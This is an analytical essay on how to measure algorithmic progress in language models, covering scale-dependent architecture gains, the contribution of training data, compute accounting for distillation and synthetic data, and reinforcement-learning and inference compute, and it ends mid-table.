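Gains that grow with compute make "the rate of algorithmic progress" ambiguous. Gundlach and colleagues give the example of a series of modern mixture-of-experts transformers that all use the same design, each trained with more compute than the last. The models after the first involve no new invention.

Suppose the compute used to train a series of models grows 4.1-fold a year, the historical rate for notable models. Measured against LSTMs, the models' efficiency improves by about 63% a year, because their advantage over LSTMs grows with scale. Gundlach and colleagues assume that, at every scale, mixture-of-experts models are twice as efficient as dense transformers, which use every parameter for every token. The same series therefore makes no progress when dense transformers are the baseline.

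Both rates are correct, but they apply to different questions. The 63% rate helps explain why models have improved so much since LSTMs. It does not show whether researchers are still finding better designs. Forecasters would be badly wrong to expect that rate to continue after compute stops growing.

The example's logic holds, but its constant factor of 2 is doubtful. In *Towards Greater Leverage*, Tian, Chen and colleagues (2025) trained over 300 models at the Chinese company Ant Group and found that the advantage of mixture-of-experts models over dense models grows with compute. For a design in which each token passes through about 3% of the sub-networks, or "experts", they predicted a more than 7-fold gain in compute efficiency at $10^{22}$ FLOP. To test this, they trained a mixture-of-experts model with 17.5 billion parameters, of which 0.85 billion act on each token, and a dense model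 with 6.1 billion parameters on the same trillion tokens. The mixture-of-experts model did slightly better with about a seventh of the compute.

Forethought's *Notes on Implications of Scale-Dependent Algorithms* cites a 20-fold gain at only $10^{20}$ FLOP from another study, so the size of the effect is uncertain. Using 7 instead of 2 would raise Gundlach and colleagues' total to about 12,000, nearly all of which would then depend on scale. But some of that gain comes from refinements made after 2023, so not all of it belongs to the period they studied.

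### What this does to compute's share

We can use these results to roughly quantify the problem of dividing credit between compute and design when the two interact. Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues estimated that physical compute grew about a million-fold. A budget a million times smaller than $1.3 \times 10^{22}$ FLOP is about $10^{16}$ FLOP, and at that scale Gundlach and colleagues estimated that all the new designs together gave a gain of only about 20-fold.

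With effective compute measured relative to the LSTM, more compute alone gives 6 orders of magnitude, the new designs alone give 1.3, and both together give 9.5. The extra 2.2 orders of magnitude appear only when a developer has both. Compute's share of the total is 63% if none of this joint gain is credited to it and 86% if all of it is. Both figures are higher than the 58% calculated from Ho, Besiroglu and colleagues' numbers, partly because Gundlach and colleagues found a smaller total gain from software.

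Large developers have also gained far more from new designs than small developers have. Gundlach and colleagues point out that a 20-fold gain over a decade is less than the 32-fold gain expected over the same period from Moore's law, the steady improvement of computer chips.

### How far to trust the extrapolation

In a review for Epoch AI, Anson Ho calls the extrapolation heroic. The largest transformer in the experiments took about $2 \times 10^{17}$ FLOP by the $6ND$ rule, so the figures for 2023 extend the lines by a factor of about 65,000 in compute. Over that distance, small errors in the exponents become large errors in the total. When Gundlach and colleagues varied the gap between the two exponents by 25% in each direction, holding the loss at $10^{16}$ FLOP to its measured value, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. The transformer and the better split accounted for most of the gain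 throughout that range.

A more basic worry is that the LSTMs may not have been as good as they could be. Gundlach and colleagues tuned the learning rate for each design and size, and they checked that one layer worked better than two, but they found very little published work on scaling LSTMs. Such settings can matter a lot. For example, a well-regarded 2017 recipe uses dropout, which randomly switches off parts of the network during training, but dropout raised a small LSTM's loss from 5.9 to 6.5.

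Weak baselines have misled researchers before. In *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025) re-tested ten rivals to AdamW, the standard optimizer. The inventors of several had described them as twice as fast as AdamW. But changing only the learning rate in a widely used AdamW recipe made AdamW up to twice as fast. Once Wen and colleagues had tuned every optimizer properly, none was more than 1.4 times as fast as AdamW.

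If the LSTMs were tuned worse as they got bigger, the comparison would be misleading, because the LSTM's line would flatten and exaggerate the transformer's growing advantage. Poorly chosen settings distorted the trend with size in a similar way in Kaplan's study. Tuning that was equally bad at every size would do little harm. If better tuning made all the LSTMs twice as efficient, the total gain would fall by half, but the slopes would stay the same.

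The experiments also used passages of only 128 tokens, which may understate the transformer's advantage, since looking back at earlier text matters more in longer passages. Gundlach and colleagues ran no experiments on data or post-training. In February 2026 Ho noted that models had improved over the previous year without much growth in training compute, which is easier to explain by better data than by designs that need scale.

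### Gains that shrink with scale

Scale can also reduce the value of an invention. Wen and colleagues found that the best new optimizers were 1.4 times as fast as AdamW for models with 0.1 billion parameters but only 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. According to Epoch AI, a researcher who helped pre-train OpenAI's GPT-4.5 said that many ideas look good in small tests but fail in large ones.

In *Rethinking LLM Advancement*, Sanderson, Foley and colleagues (2025) proposed dividing inventions into "compute-dependent" ones, which help mainly at large scale, and "compute-independent" ones, which help at any scale. They tested several inventions on small GPT-2-style models, training each model for 50,000 steps. A gain below 1 means the invention made training less efficient.

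| Change | Gain at about 50 million parameters | Gain at about 110 million |
|---|---|---|
| Multi-query attention | 0.67 | 0.93 |
| Sparse attention | 0.52 | 0.96 |
| Layer normalization | 1.84 | 1.42 |
| Rotary position encoding | 1.87 | 1.35 |
| Layer normalization, rotary encoding and FlashAttention | 3.48 | 1.80 |

Sanderson and colleagues classify multi-query and sparse attention as compute-dependent, and the results improve with model size. But neither beats the baseline at either size tested, so their benefit at large scale is a guess based on two model sizes. The supposedly compute-independent changes lost about half of their combined gain when the model roughly doubled in size. If that continued, they would help a large model very little.

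The results are also not entirely consistent. In the larger model, sparse attention reached a lower loss than the baseline, which should give a gain of at least 1 by the paper's definition. The experiments are better evidence that gains change with size than that inventions fall into two groups.

In a later essay, *How fast can algorithms advance capabilities?*, team member Josephson (2025) estimates that compute-dependent inventions account for perhaps 99% of the total historical gain. Josephson credits Tom Davidson with the economist-style objection that researchers can find good designs by extrapolating from small experiments, without huge runs. Josephson replies that a "small" experiment at a leading company now uses dozens or hundreds of top chips, which is enough to reveal many effects of scale. Forethought adds that a scale-dependent design becomes easier to notice as compute grows.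 For example, even a badly built transformer would obviously beat an LSTM at today's budgets.

### What a count of operations leaves out

Multi-query attention became popular because it speeds up text generation, a benefit that training FLOP don't measure. A transformer compares tokens in many parallel "heads", and each head normally stores its own numbers for every earlier token. Multi-query attention saves memory by making the heads share one set. According to Sanderson and colleagues, this hardly changed training speed in the original 2019 tests, but it cut the time to generate each token from 46 microseconds to 3.8. The memory saving matters more for larger models and longer passages.

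Long passages were impractical in early transformers because they filled the chip's memory and left most of its arithmetic units idle. *The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* describes how later designs kept most of the memory savings of multi-query attention while recovering most of the quality it had lost. Byrnes considers these inventions very important but doesn't know of a good way to express them as a gain in compute.

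FlashAttention saves time without removing operations. It does the attention calculation in blocks, so the chip moves less data to and from its slower memory. In Sanderson and colleagues' larger model, it cut training time from 484 minutes to 320, but its compute-equivalent gain was exactly 1. Byrnes notes that such savings are limited, because a chip can't run at more than 100% of its maximum speed.

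A mixture-of-experts model needs more memory than its amount of arithmetic suggests. Tian and colleagues' model does as much arithmetic as a model with 0.85 billion parameters, but the computers running it must hold all 17.5 billion of its parameters in memory.

Other design work keeps training runs from failing. RMSNorm and the newer learning-rate schedules save few operations, but Gundlach and colleagues say they make training noticeably more stable. In their ablation, the optimizer SGD looked only 1.67 times worse than AdamW, but they found it nearly impossible to train a transformer with SGD in batches of more than 128 passages. Without large batches, a training run can't make good use of many chips at once. So some of the credit for growth in compute belongs to the design work that made large runs possible.

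### The bitter lesson

*The Bitter Lesson* (Sutton, 2019), a short essay by a pioneer of reinforcement learning, is the best-known argument for the importance of compute. It starts from the premise that computation keeps getting cheaper, so far more of it becomes available in slightly more time than a research project takes. Researchers nevertheless tend to work as if the amount were fixed.

The essay then claims that two general methods, search and learning, keep improving as they get more computation. Building in human knowledge helps at first and satisfies the researcher, but the gains level off and the added complexity hinders further progress. Sutton concludes that the breakthroughs eventually come from the general methods.

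The evidence comes from four fields. Chess researchers tried to encode human understanding of the game, but in 1997 a program based on massive search beat Kasparov. Go followed the same course 20 years later, with programs that also learned from self-play. In speech recognition, statistical methods beat systems built on knowledge of words and the human vocal tract. In computer vision, learned features replaced hand-designed ones.

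Sutton's premise about cheaper computation has held up, but unexpectedly, training compute has grown even faster than his argument needs, mostly because companies are spending more. That growth in spending isn't inevitable. His claim about learning fits the scaling laws, although returns diminish. His chess example is weaker than it looks, because modern software could have matched Kasparov on a 1997 home computer. But that software still relies on search, so the case for general methods holds.

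The LSTM is harder to reconcile with Sutton's argument. Like the transformer, it is a general learning method with little built-in human knowledge, yet it gains less from extra compute. Choosing learning over built-in knowledge therefore leaves much undecided, because researchers still have to find the learning methods that scale well.

### Brooks and the hardware lottery

The roboticist Rodney Brooks replied to Sutton within a week in *A Better Lesson*. His main objection is that human ingenuity moves elsewhere rather than disappearing, since people still design the network, choose the training method and label the data. Convolutional networks, the great success in image recognition at the time, had built into them the human idea that an object is the same wherever it appears in the picture. Brooks thought that making a network learn this from examples would increase the computation needed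 for training by many orders of magnitude.

Brooks also argued that Moore's law was slowing, that a self-driving car's computers used about 2,500 watts while a human brain uses 20, and that people learn from a handful of examples while neural networks need millions. The right measure of a solution is the total resources it requires, including human work.

Sutton's essay allows for part of this. He names convolution as one of the few ideas that modern vision systems keep, and he asks researchers to build in methods for finding knowledge instead of the knowledge itself. Later results went against Brooks on convolution. In 2020 Google researchers showed that a transformer with almost no built-in knowledge of images could match the best convolutional networks if it trained on enough pictures. It did worse with fewer pictures, so convolution was useful mainly to people with less data and compute,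 much as Sutton would predict. Brooks's point that human work moves into the training data has held up better, since developers now pay experts large sums to produce that data.

In *The Hardware Lottery*, Hooker (2020) says an idea wins the "hardware lottery" when it succeeds because it suits the available chips and software, whether or not it is better than its rivals. Researchers had most of the components of deep neural networks by the end of the 1980s, but ordinary processors were bad at multiplying large tables of numbers. The networks became practical only when researchers started using graphics chips made for video games. In 2012 a Google team used 16,000 processor cores to train a network that recognized cats, and a year later another team did the same with two cores and four graphics chips.

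A method that seems to use compute well may therefore only suit the computers people happen to have. Hooker suggests that capsule networks, a design for image recognition, may have been held back because they run very badly on AI chips, though reasonably well on ordinary processors. *Beyond Moore's Law* (2025) raises the same concern about language models. Chipmakers now optimize for transformers, which makes it harder for alternatives such as text diffusion to compete. Hooker admits that such claims are hard to test, because nobody can observe how an idea would have done on different hardware.

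### The transformer as a test case

The transformer supports part of each argument. People invented it, as Brooks would insist, and no amount of compute would have turned an LSTM into a transformer. But its designers put in very little knowledge of language. An LSTM's structure makes it process words in order, whereas attention by itself ignores word order, so transformers need position encodings.

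The transformer also uses a lot of computation. It compares every token with every earlier one, so doubling the length of a passage roughly quadruples the comparisons, while an LSTM's work only doubles. But the transformer can process all the tokens of a training passage at once, so it makes much better use of parallel chips.

The transformer design was already useful at modest scale. Sanderson and colleagues report that in the original 2017 translation tests, the smaller transformer matched the best rival system from English to French with about a twentieth of the training compute. The design became much more valuable as compute grew. This is close to Sutton's view, except that the gain came from human design and compute together.

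The hardware lottery explains some of the transformer's success but probably not all of it. Gundlach and colleagues measure compute in operations rather than hours, so running slowly on parallel chips doesn't count against LSTMs in their comparison. LSTMs still need many times as much compute as transformers, and the factor grows with scale. However, the method can't correct for differences in how much effort researchers have put into each design. Because transformers suited the hardware, thousands of people have spent years learning how to train them at large scale, and hardly anyone has done the same for LSTMs.

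## How much better training data contributes

The text used to train language models has changed more since 2019 than their design has. OpenAI trained GPT-2 on web pages that Reddit users had linked to, and the public copy of that collection has about 9 billion tokens. Developers now train on trillions of tokens, discard most of the text they collect, and use other models to write some of their training text.

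Most of the growth in training text is part of the growth in compute. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* puts the growth of training datasets at 2.5-fold a year, and under the Chinchilla rule, fivefold growth in compute already requires about 2.2-fold growth in text.

Improving the quality of training text, unlike adding more of it, doesn't increase the number of operations needed to train a model. Developers improve quality by filtering out poor pages, removing near-copies (deduplication) and choosing the mixture of web pages, code and books. Most studies include the benefit in "algorithmic progress". They also include the benefit of text written by other models there, even though training those models took compute.

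### Millidge's argument

In August 2025 the AI researcher Beren Millidge argued that most of what forecasters call algorithmic progress is progress in data. Millidge could name few recent methods that had a large effect. The main one was reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers, which also depends on having good problems.

Millidge compares Meta's Llama 2 with Alibaba's Qwen3, which has almost the same architecture and training set-up but is far more capable. Qwen3 was trained on large amounts of synthetic mathematics, code and exam-style questions, while Llama 2 was trained mostly on ordinary web pages. Spending by AI developers also suggests that better data matters. The data suppliers Scale AI and Surge AI each had revenue of around $1 billion, mostly from these developers.

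The comparison overstates the effect of data quality. Llama 2 trained on 2 trillion tokens and Qwen3 on about 36 trillion, so for models of equal size Qwen3 also used 18 times the compute. Millidge admits that his argument rests on experience in the field rather than detailed evidence. Anson Ho of Epoch AI calls it the best case for data that he knows of. He isn't convinced by the numbers, though, because some studies that tried to exclude distilled models and synthetic data still found very fast progress.

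Millidge also proposed training an old and a new design on old and new data, with the same compute, to see where the gains come from.

### Patel and Han's experiment

The podcaster Dwarkesh Patel and co-author J. Han published a test of this kind in September 2026. For each year from 2019 to 2025, they chose one public model recipe and one public text collection. The recipes range from GPT-2 to OLMo-2 and cover the architecture, optimizer, learning-rate schedule and starting parameter values. The collections range from OpenWebText, the public copy of GPT-2's training text, to UltraFineWeb. Patel and Han trained models on combinations of recipe and collection, with budgets from $10^{17}$ to $10^{19}$ FLOP. They used the same tokenizer throughout and searched for the best model size for each combination.

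Patel and Han compared the models using OLMES, an average of ten fairly easy benchmarks, mostly multiple-choice questions, because they couldn't compare them by loss. Researchers usually measure loss on held-out text from the training collection, and some collections are easier to predict than others. A collection full of copied legal notices would give a very low loss and a useless model. Testing every model on the same outside text avoids that problem but favours whichever collection most resembles the test. Gundlach and colleagues cited this difficulty as one reason data is hard to study in their framework.

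At $10^{19}$ FLOP, better data gave a compute-equivalent gain of 12.0 and better recipes a gain of 3.7. On a log scale data gets about two thirds of the credit:

$$\frac{\log 12.0}{\log 12.0 + \log 3.7} \approx 0.65$$

Patel and Han found that changing the recipe and the data together improved efficiency 1.57-fold a year, or about 15-fold over the six years to 2025. If the two gains were independent, the joint gain would be $12.0 \times 3.7 \approx 44$-fold, so they overlap a lot. If both single gains are measured from the 2019 combination, the new recipe improves efficiency only 1.25-fold for a developer who already has the new data, and the new data improves it about 4-fold for one who already has the new recipe. Data's share of the joint gain is then 92% if it changes first and 52% if it changes last, averaging 72%.

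Patel and Han nevertheless describe the two as mostly independent, because a formula that adds a model effect and a data effect explains 88% of the variation in scores across all 49 combinations at $3.16 \times 10^{18}$ FLOP. But an additive formula would explain 97% of the variation even if the two gains overlapped enough to turn 44 into 15, assuming both built up evenly over the seven years on a log scale. The 88% therefore can't rule out an overlap of this size, and the joint gain is direct evidence for one. Data still accounts for at least half of the improvement in either order.

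The experiment is also very small, with its largest runs using about 1/30,000 of GPT-3's training compute. Patel and Han think better data may matter less for large models, because they have room to learn from both good and bad text, while small models waste limited capacity on bad text. They tuned only the learning rate carefully, so the newer recipes may not have performed at their best.

How much a dataset appears to help also depends on the test. Models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 sources that include patents, court opinions and medical papers, scored much worse than models trained on the older OpenWebText. Patel and Han attribute this to the test, OLMES, whose questions are about ordinary English prose. Models trained on the Pile might have scored higher than the OpenWebText models on a test of legal or medical knowledge.

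The figure of 3.7 also doesn't measure everything that better designs have contributed. Patel and Han think design work was valuable mainly because it made large amounts of compute usable, by keeping long runs stable and fitting bigger models into memory. These benefits barely show up in a comparison at $10^{19}$ FLOP. Their data comparison left out synthetic text, expert-written material and other new sources. Most of the collections they used were selected from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages, so the 12-fold gain comes largely from choosing better text from a finite supply.

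### DataComp-LM

Li, Fang and colleagues (2024) tested training data in *DataComp-LM* using about a thousand times as much compute as Patel and Han's largest runs. They collected 240 trillion tokens from Common Crawl, fixed the training recipe at each of five scales, and varied only the text. They ran 416 experiments on models with up to 6.9 billion parameters and scored the models on up to 53 tasks.

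Much of the gain came from filtering. On a scale where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect, a model with 1.4 billion parameters scored 27.5 when the team used ordinary rules to remove spam and duplicates. Keeping only the pages that other sites were most likely to link to lowered the score to 26.1. The best filter, a simple classifier that picks out text resembling a set of good examples, raised the score from 27.5 to 30.2.

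The choice of examples mattered a lot. With Wikipedia as the example of good text, a larger model scored 35.7. With written instructions and answers, plus popular posts from a Reddit forum that explains things in simple terms, it scored 41.0. This fits Millidge's exam-coaching comparison, since the filter favours text in the style of the tests. Leaked test questions don't seem to explain the result, because removing text that overlapped with MMLU questions did not lower the MMLU score.

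Adding Wikipedia, books, code and scientific papers improved the weaker collections of training text but made the best one worse. Deduplication also improves the text, but the two deduplication methods Li and colleagues compared gave almost the same scores.

The final model had 7 billion parameters and trained on 2.6 trillion tokens. It used 6.6 times less compute than Llama 3 8B and scored 64% on MMLU, against Llama's 66%. That ratio exaggerates the value of the data, because Llama 3 8B trained on far more text than is efficient for its size. By the corrected Chinchilla formula, a developer who divided compute efficiently between model size and training text would need only about 2.5 times as much compute as the final model used, rather than 6.6 times, to reduce the reducible loss to Llama's level.

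Gundlach and colleagues read the same study as showing that most older web datasets are within a factor of three of one another in compute efficiency, while the new dataset brings a gain of about ten. This fits Patel and Han's 12-fold gain, because their newest collection also relies on a trained filter. The pattern also suggests that gains from data came unevenly, with a large jump once developers began to filter with models. Gundlach and colleagues had allowed a factor of three for data in their total of 76 at small scale. Using 12 instead would raise the total to about 300, still far short of the 22,000 they set out to explain.

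### Whose compute to count

A filter needs some compute of its own, but usually not much. Distillation and synthetic data raise a bigger problem, because they transfer the results of one model's training to another. The figure of 3% for DistilBERT, for instance, leaves out the cost of training BERT itself. Epoch AI identifies three costs in such a case: training the student, training the teacher, and running the teacher to produce outputs for the student to imitate. If $k$ students share the teacher's training cost equally, the compute to charge to each is

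$$C_{\text{student}} + C_{\text{outputs}} + \frac{C_{\text{teacher}}}{k}$$

Leaving aside the cost of the outputs, DistilBERT's apparent efficiency depends almost entirely on $k$:

| Treatment of BERT's training compute | Cost of DistilBERT, if BERT cost 100 | Apparent gain |
|---|---|---|
| Left out | 3 | 33-fold |
| Shared among ten students | 13 | 8-fold |
| Charged in full | 103 | none |

A company that already has the teacher model, as Nvidia did for Minitron 4B, can ignore the compute used to train it, but a newcomer starting from scratch can't. Estimates of software progress often leave out this compute and then treat the result as if it applied to newcomers. Ho and colleagues warn that distillation and synthetic data may therefore heavily influence their own estimate. There is no settled convention for which activities to count, and *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*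 (2025) lists that choice among the key challenges for any standard.

Experiments confirm that counting the compute used to train the teacher can reverse the conclusion. In *Distillation Scaling Laws*, Busbridge, Shidani and colleagues (2025) trained teachers and students with 143 million to 12.6 billion parameters. Distillation beat ordinary training when the teacher already existed or served many students, but only up to an amount of compute that grew with the student's size. When a teacher had to be trained for just one student, ordinary training was the better use of compute. Given enough data or compute, ordinary training always did at least as well as distillation. A better teacher could produce a worse student, because its outputs were too hard for the student to imitate.

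Gains from synthetic text also depend partly on compute. According to Epoch AI, generating the synthetic data for Microsoft's phi-4 took about 25% of the model's pre-training compute. That figure doesn't include the compute used to train GPT-4o, the stronger model that wrote the text.

Roberts, Ahmed and colleagues (2026), in *Rewriting Scaling Laws for Synthetic Data with Compute and Data Constraints*, charge for the writing. They had a model restate web pages as tutorials, tables, lists of questions and answers, or mathematical explanations. If a fraction $R$ of the $D$ training tokens are rewrites by a model with $N_r$ parameters, the total compute is

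$$C = 6ND + 4N_r R D$$

The 4 is the sum of 2 operations per parameter to read each original token and 2 to write each new one. In the largest run, at $10^{22}$ FLOP, the trained model had 22 billion parameters and the rewriter had 1.7 billion. The best share of rewrites was 32%, and writing them took under 2% of the compute. But training the rewriter took about $1.1 \times 10^{23}$ FLOP, eleven times as much as the whole run, which the formula does not include.

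The new model predicted text better than its rewriter on 10 of 16 sources, so a rewriter's ability does not cap that of the models that learn from it. The gains in code and mathematics seem to come more from the rewriter's own training data and compute. In those subjects, the best share of rewrites in the new model's training data reached 100%, probably because the rewriter had trained on better code and mathematics than the web pages contained.

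### Repeating a limited supply of text

Strict filtering also leaves much less text to train on. Li and colleagues' final web dataset has 3.8 trillion tokens, less than 2% of the pool. At 20 tokens per parameter, that is enough for a training run of about $4 \times 10^{24}$ FLOP, less than a hundredth of Grok 4's training compute. Training on every token four times would raise this to about $7 \times 10^{25}$ FLOP.

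Muennighoff, Rush and colleagues (2023) showed in *Scaling Data-Constrained Language Models* that repeating text is worthwhile, though each further pass (epoch) helps less. Text repeated for up to about four epochs was nearly as good as new text. They also found that adding code let developers scale about twice as far.

Chai and Xiong (2026), in *What Is a Repeated Token Worth?*, measured the value of repetition more directly. They trained a model several times over on $U$ unique tokens, for $D$ tokens in all, and found the amount of fresh text $U_{\text{eq}}$ that would have given the same loss. The average value of a repeated token is then

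$$\eta = \frac{U_{\text{eq}} - U}{D - U}$$

Suppose a model trained for four epochs on a billion tokens performs as well as one trained on 3.4 billion different tokens. Its 3 billion repeated tokens were worth 2.4 billion new ones, so $\eta$ is 0.8. In the experiments, a token in the second epoch was worth 0.87 to 1.02 of a new one. The average value of repeated tokens fell to a half after four or five epochs when total training was at most 20 tokens per parameter, and after about ten epochs at 300 tokens per parameter.

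With a fixed stock of text, more compute eventually makes the model worse. For 500 million unique tokens, Chai and Xiong predict that loss is lowest for a model with 164 million parameters trained for 5.3 epochs, and that a larger model or more epochs would raise it. Their main experiments used a single training recipe and models with at most 361 million parameters, so the exact limits may differ for large models. But a scaling law fitted to plentiful text would not show this limit at all.

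### When public text runs out

Villalobos and colleagues estimated in 2024 that developers would be training on roughly all public human text, about 300 trillion tokens, sometime between 2026 and 2032. If datasets grew 2.5-fold a year from the 36 trillion tokens used for Qwen3 in 2025, they would reach that size in a little over two years. New text won't postpone the date for long, because the web grows roughly linearly while training compute grows exponentially (*Training Optimal Large Diffusion Language Models*, 2025).

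*Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) describes frontier training as already shifting from a shortage of compute to a shortage of text. If developers already use nearly all public text, a further hundredfold increase in compute would require about ten times as much text as is publicly available, according to the Chinchilla rule.

### Synthetic text as a substitute

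Developers can use compute to replace some of the missing text. *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining* (2026) cites evidence that rephrasing web pages speeds up training about threefold, and that a mix with about 30% rephrased text speeds it up fivefold to tenfold. Roberts and colleagues note that earlier scaling studies of such mixtures did not count the compute needed to produce the rewrites.

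Many of these experiments use a generator stronger than the model being trained, which doesn't help a developer trying to build the world's most capable model. Roberts and colleagues therefore tried a rewriter of the same size as the final model. They trained it for one epoch on the same 5 billion tokens of web text, plus 1,000 documents that a much stronger model had rewritten as examples. Models trained only on the original text began to get worse after about three epochs. Models trained with added rewrites did better than the best of those runs at every size tested, up to 3 billion parameters.

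For the largest of these models and the largest budget, equal to 24 epochs, the best mixture tested was 71% rewrites. By the compute formula, writing them used about a third of that budget. The formula again omits training the rewriter, but that would add only about 4%. The improvement here comes from compute and not from a stronger model's knowledge, so a study would be wrong to credit it to "better data".

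Larger models seem to gain more from synthetic text. *Data-efficient pre-training by scaling synthetic megadocs* (2026) found that it reduced loss more in models with 1.5 billion parameters than in models with 300 million, and that using a more capable model to generate the text eventually stops helping. In *It's All Training* (2026), small models trained entirely on synthetic text scored highest for their size on a test of factual accuracy, with 10 to 140 times fewer training tokens than others. That token count excludes the compute used for the models that wrote the text.

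### Buying tasks

Developers also pay people to build training environments, mainly for reinforcement learning. An environment is a simulated program or website with tasks for a model to attempt and an automatic grader. Barber and Denain interviewed 18 people in the industry, who mostly put the price at $200 to $2,000 per task. A copy of a website costs about $20,000, and a good replica of a complex product such as Slack can cost around $300,000.

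In September 2025 The Information reported that Anthropic had discussed spending more than $1 billion on environments over the following year. That would be about a quarter of what the company spent on training compute in 2025, which was $4.1 billion according to Epoch AI. A count of training FLOP includes the model's attempts at tasks in these environments, but not the human work of designing them. Environments and compute also depend on each other. A model learns nothing from a task if every attempt fails, so buyers look for tasks that a model solves at least 2% or 3% of the time, and a stronger model can learn from harder ones.

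Millidge took the need for so much hand-made material as a sign that current models lack something essential in how they learn, and moved slightly towards expecting human-level AI later. Forethought's *Data bottlenecks won’t prevent an intelligence explosion* (2026) examines the related worry that AI would need millions of recorded examples of every job, which could take decades to collect. It concludes that data shortages would slow a period in which AI rapidly improves itself, but probably wouldn't stop progress from accelerating.

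## Compute spent after and around the main training run

Pre-training once used almost all of a model's compute, so one number was nearly enough to describe it. Until about September 2024, developers typically used 100 times as much compute for pre-training as for post-training, according to Epoch AI's *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5* (2025). Since then they have put far more into reinforcement learning and into running finished models. They also use several times as much compute for experiments as for the training runs that produce released models. The $6ND$ rule doesn't count the compute used for reinforcement learning, running finished models or experiments.

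### Post-training before reasoning models

Early post-training produced large gains at little added cost. In 2023 Davidson and colleagues reviewed five kinds of technique: tool use, better prompts, programs that let a model work in several steps, ways to choose among several answers, and ways to generate training data. A single technique typically improved performance as much as a 5- to 30-fold increase in training compute, while fine-tuning usually cost less than 1% as much as the original training run. The gains were measured on different benchmarks, so they can't meaningfully be multiplied together.

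The first reasoning models brought another large gain. According to Epoch AI, Ho and Berg estimated in 2025 that these models cut the training compute needed to reach a given score on GPQA and on MATH, a set of competition problems, by a factor of about 10. The estimate excludes the extra compute the models use to write out their long reasoning.

### Reinforcement learning on checkable tasks

Developers train reasoning models mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. In the experiments by Khatri, Madaan and colleagues (2025), in *The Art of Scaling Reinforcement Learning Compute for LLMs*, the model wrote 16 solutions to each mathematics problem. A program gave solution $i$ a reward $r_i$, depending on whether the final answer was right, and then subtracted the average reward for that problem:

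$$\hat{A}_i = r_i - \frac{1}{16}\sum_{j=1}^{16} r_j$$

Suppose a right solution scores 1, a wrong one scores 0, and 4 of the 16 solutions are right. The right solutions then get $+0.75$ and the wrong ones $-0.25$, so the optimizer makes the tokens in the right solutions more probable and those in the wrong ones less probable. If all 16 are right or all 16 are wrong, every value is zero and the model learns nothing from that problem.

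Khatri and colleagues used more than 400,000 chip-hours, mostly on a model with 8 billion parameters. They tracked its pass rate $R$, the share of right answers, on 1,000 problems that they had kept out of training. It followed an S-curve:

$$R(C) = R_0 + \frac{A - R_0}{1 + (C_{\text{mid}}/C)^B}$$

Here $R_0$ is the starting pass rate, $A$ is the ceiling, $C_{\text{mid}}$ is the compute needed for half of the possible gain, and $B$ sets how steeply the curve rises. For the team's best recipe $B$ was about 2, so a ninefold increase in compute, from a third of $C_{\text{mid}}$ to three times $C_{\text{mid}}$, takes the model from 10% to 90% of the possible gain. Ten times more compute after that can add at most the remaining 10%. Returns to pre-training rise more gradually and don't level off so abruptly.

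Some changes in method affected only how fast the model learned. For example, running the chips that generate solutions at the same time as the chips that update the model reduced idle time, so the model approached about the same ceiling sooner. The study measures compute in chip-hours, which include idle time, and a FLOP count would not include part of this gain. Other changes moved the ceiling. More precise arithmetic in the model's last layer raised it from 0.52 to 0.61.

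The compute-equivalent gain cannot measure software progress when a new method raises the performance ceiling. If the old method can never pass 0.52, no amount of extra compute will bring it to 0.6. The gain also depends on the rest of the training recipe. In the 8-billion-parameter model, the precise arithmetic made little difference once Khatri and colleagues had combined it with their other improvements.

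Small tests can also lead researchers to choose the wrong method. Longer solutions and larger batches slowed learning at first but raised the level of performance the model could eventually reach. A larger model, a mixture of experts, outperformed the 8-billion-parameter model with a sixth of its reinforcement-learning compute, so compute spent on pre-training can make later training more productive.

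The ceilings are less certain than the formula suggests. *How RL Reshapes LLM Reasoning* (2026) points out that most runs end long before the curve flattens, and that a straight line against the logarithm of compute fits them about as well as the formula does. Its forecasts were reliable for mathematics up to twice the compute used in the fit, but less so for coding and planning. Khatri and colleagues extended their largest runs by a factor of two to three, while Marin's pre-training forecast covered a 300-fold increase.

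### How much of training goes to this stage

DeepSeek used 100,000 chip-hours of reinforcement learning to train its reasoning model R1-Zero, which Khatri and colleagues put at 3.75% of the pre-training compute. Other developers then raised this share quickly. OpenAI used more than 10 times as much reinforcement-learning compute for o3 as for o1, and xAI made a similar jump from Grok 3 to Grok 4. Epoch AI cites an estimate that reinforcement-learning compute is growing tenfold every four months. At that rate, reinforcement learning that started at 1% of pre-training compute would match pre-training after eight months, so the growth could not last long without a huge rise in total training compute.

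No leading developer's current split of compute between the main training run and post-training is public. *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement*, from September 2026, still lists post-training compute among the figures companies would need to release. Even for OpenAI's first reasoning models, Epoch AI could only assume that the extra training used between 1% and 30% as much compute as training the base model.

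Research from 2026 focuses more on how developers should divide their compute than on how they do. *Understanding Reasoning from Pretraining to Post-Training* (2026) finds that extra pre-training is the better use of a small budget, and that reinforcement learning should get a growing share as the budget rises. *An Analytical Model of Compute-limited Multistage Training Pipelines* (2026) finds that, in a simplified mathematical model of training, pre-training always gets the largest share, while the best share for reinforcement learning first rises with the budget and then falls. Neither paper can establish which split is best for frontier models, because the first one's experiments include models with only 20 million parameters and the second is theoretical.

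*Where Should RL Post-Training Compute Go?* (Wilhelm, 2026) divides the reinforcement-learning compute budget into generating attempts, scoring them and updating the model. A larger model uses more compute per token, so the same budget covers fewer attempts or updates. Two developers could therefore report the same total but have trained their models quite differently.

### Buying ability with inference compute

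A trained model does about 2 operations per active parameter for every token it writes. An answer with 10,000 tokens of reasoning therefore takes about 100 times as much compute as a 100-token answer. Reasoning models use the extra tokens to divide a problem into steps, check results and start again after a mistake.

Repeated attempts are another way to use inference compute. If each attempt succeeds with probability $p$, independently of the others, the chance that at least one of $k$ attempts succeeds is

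$$1 - (1-p)^k$$

On a single problem this rises fast. With $p = 5\%$, ten attempts give a 40% chance and a hundred give more than 99%. A benchmark contains problems of varying difficulty, however, which makes its curve much flatter. Take an invented benchmark with five equal groups of problems, on which a model's chance per attempt is 50%, 5%, 0.5%, 0.05% and 0.005%:

| Attempts per problem | Relative running cost | Problems solved |
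|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 11% |
| 10 | 10 | 29% |
| 100 | 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 69% |

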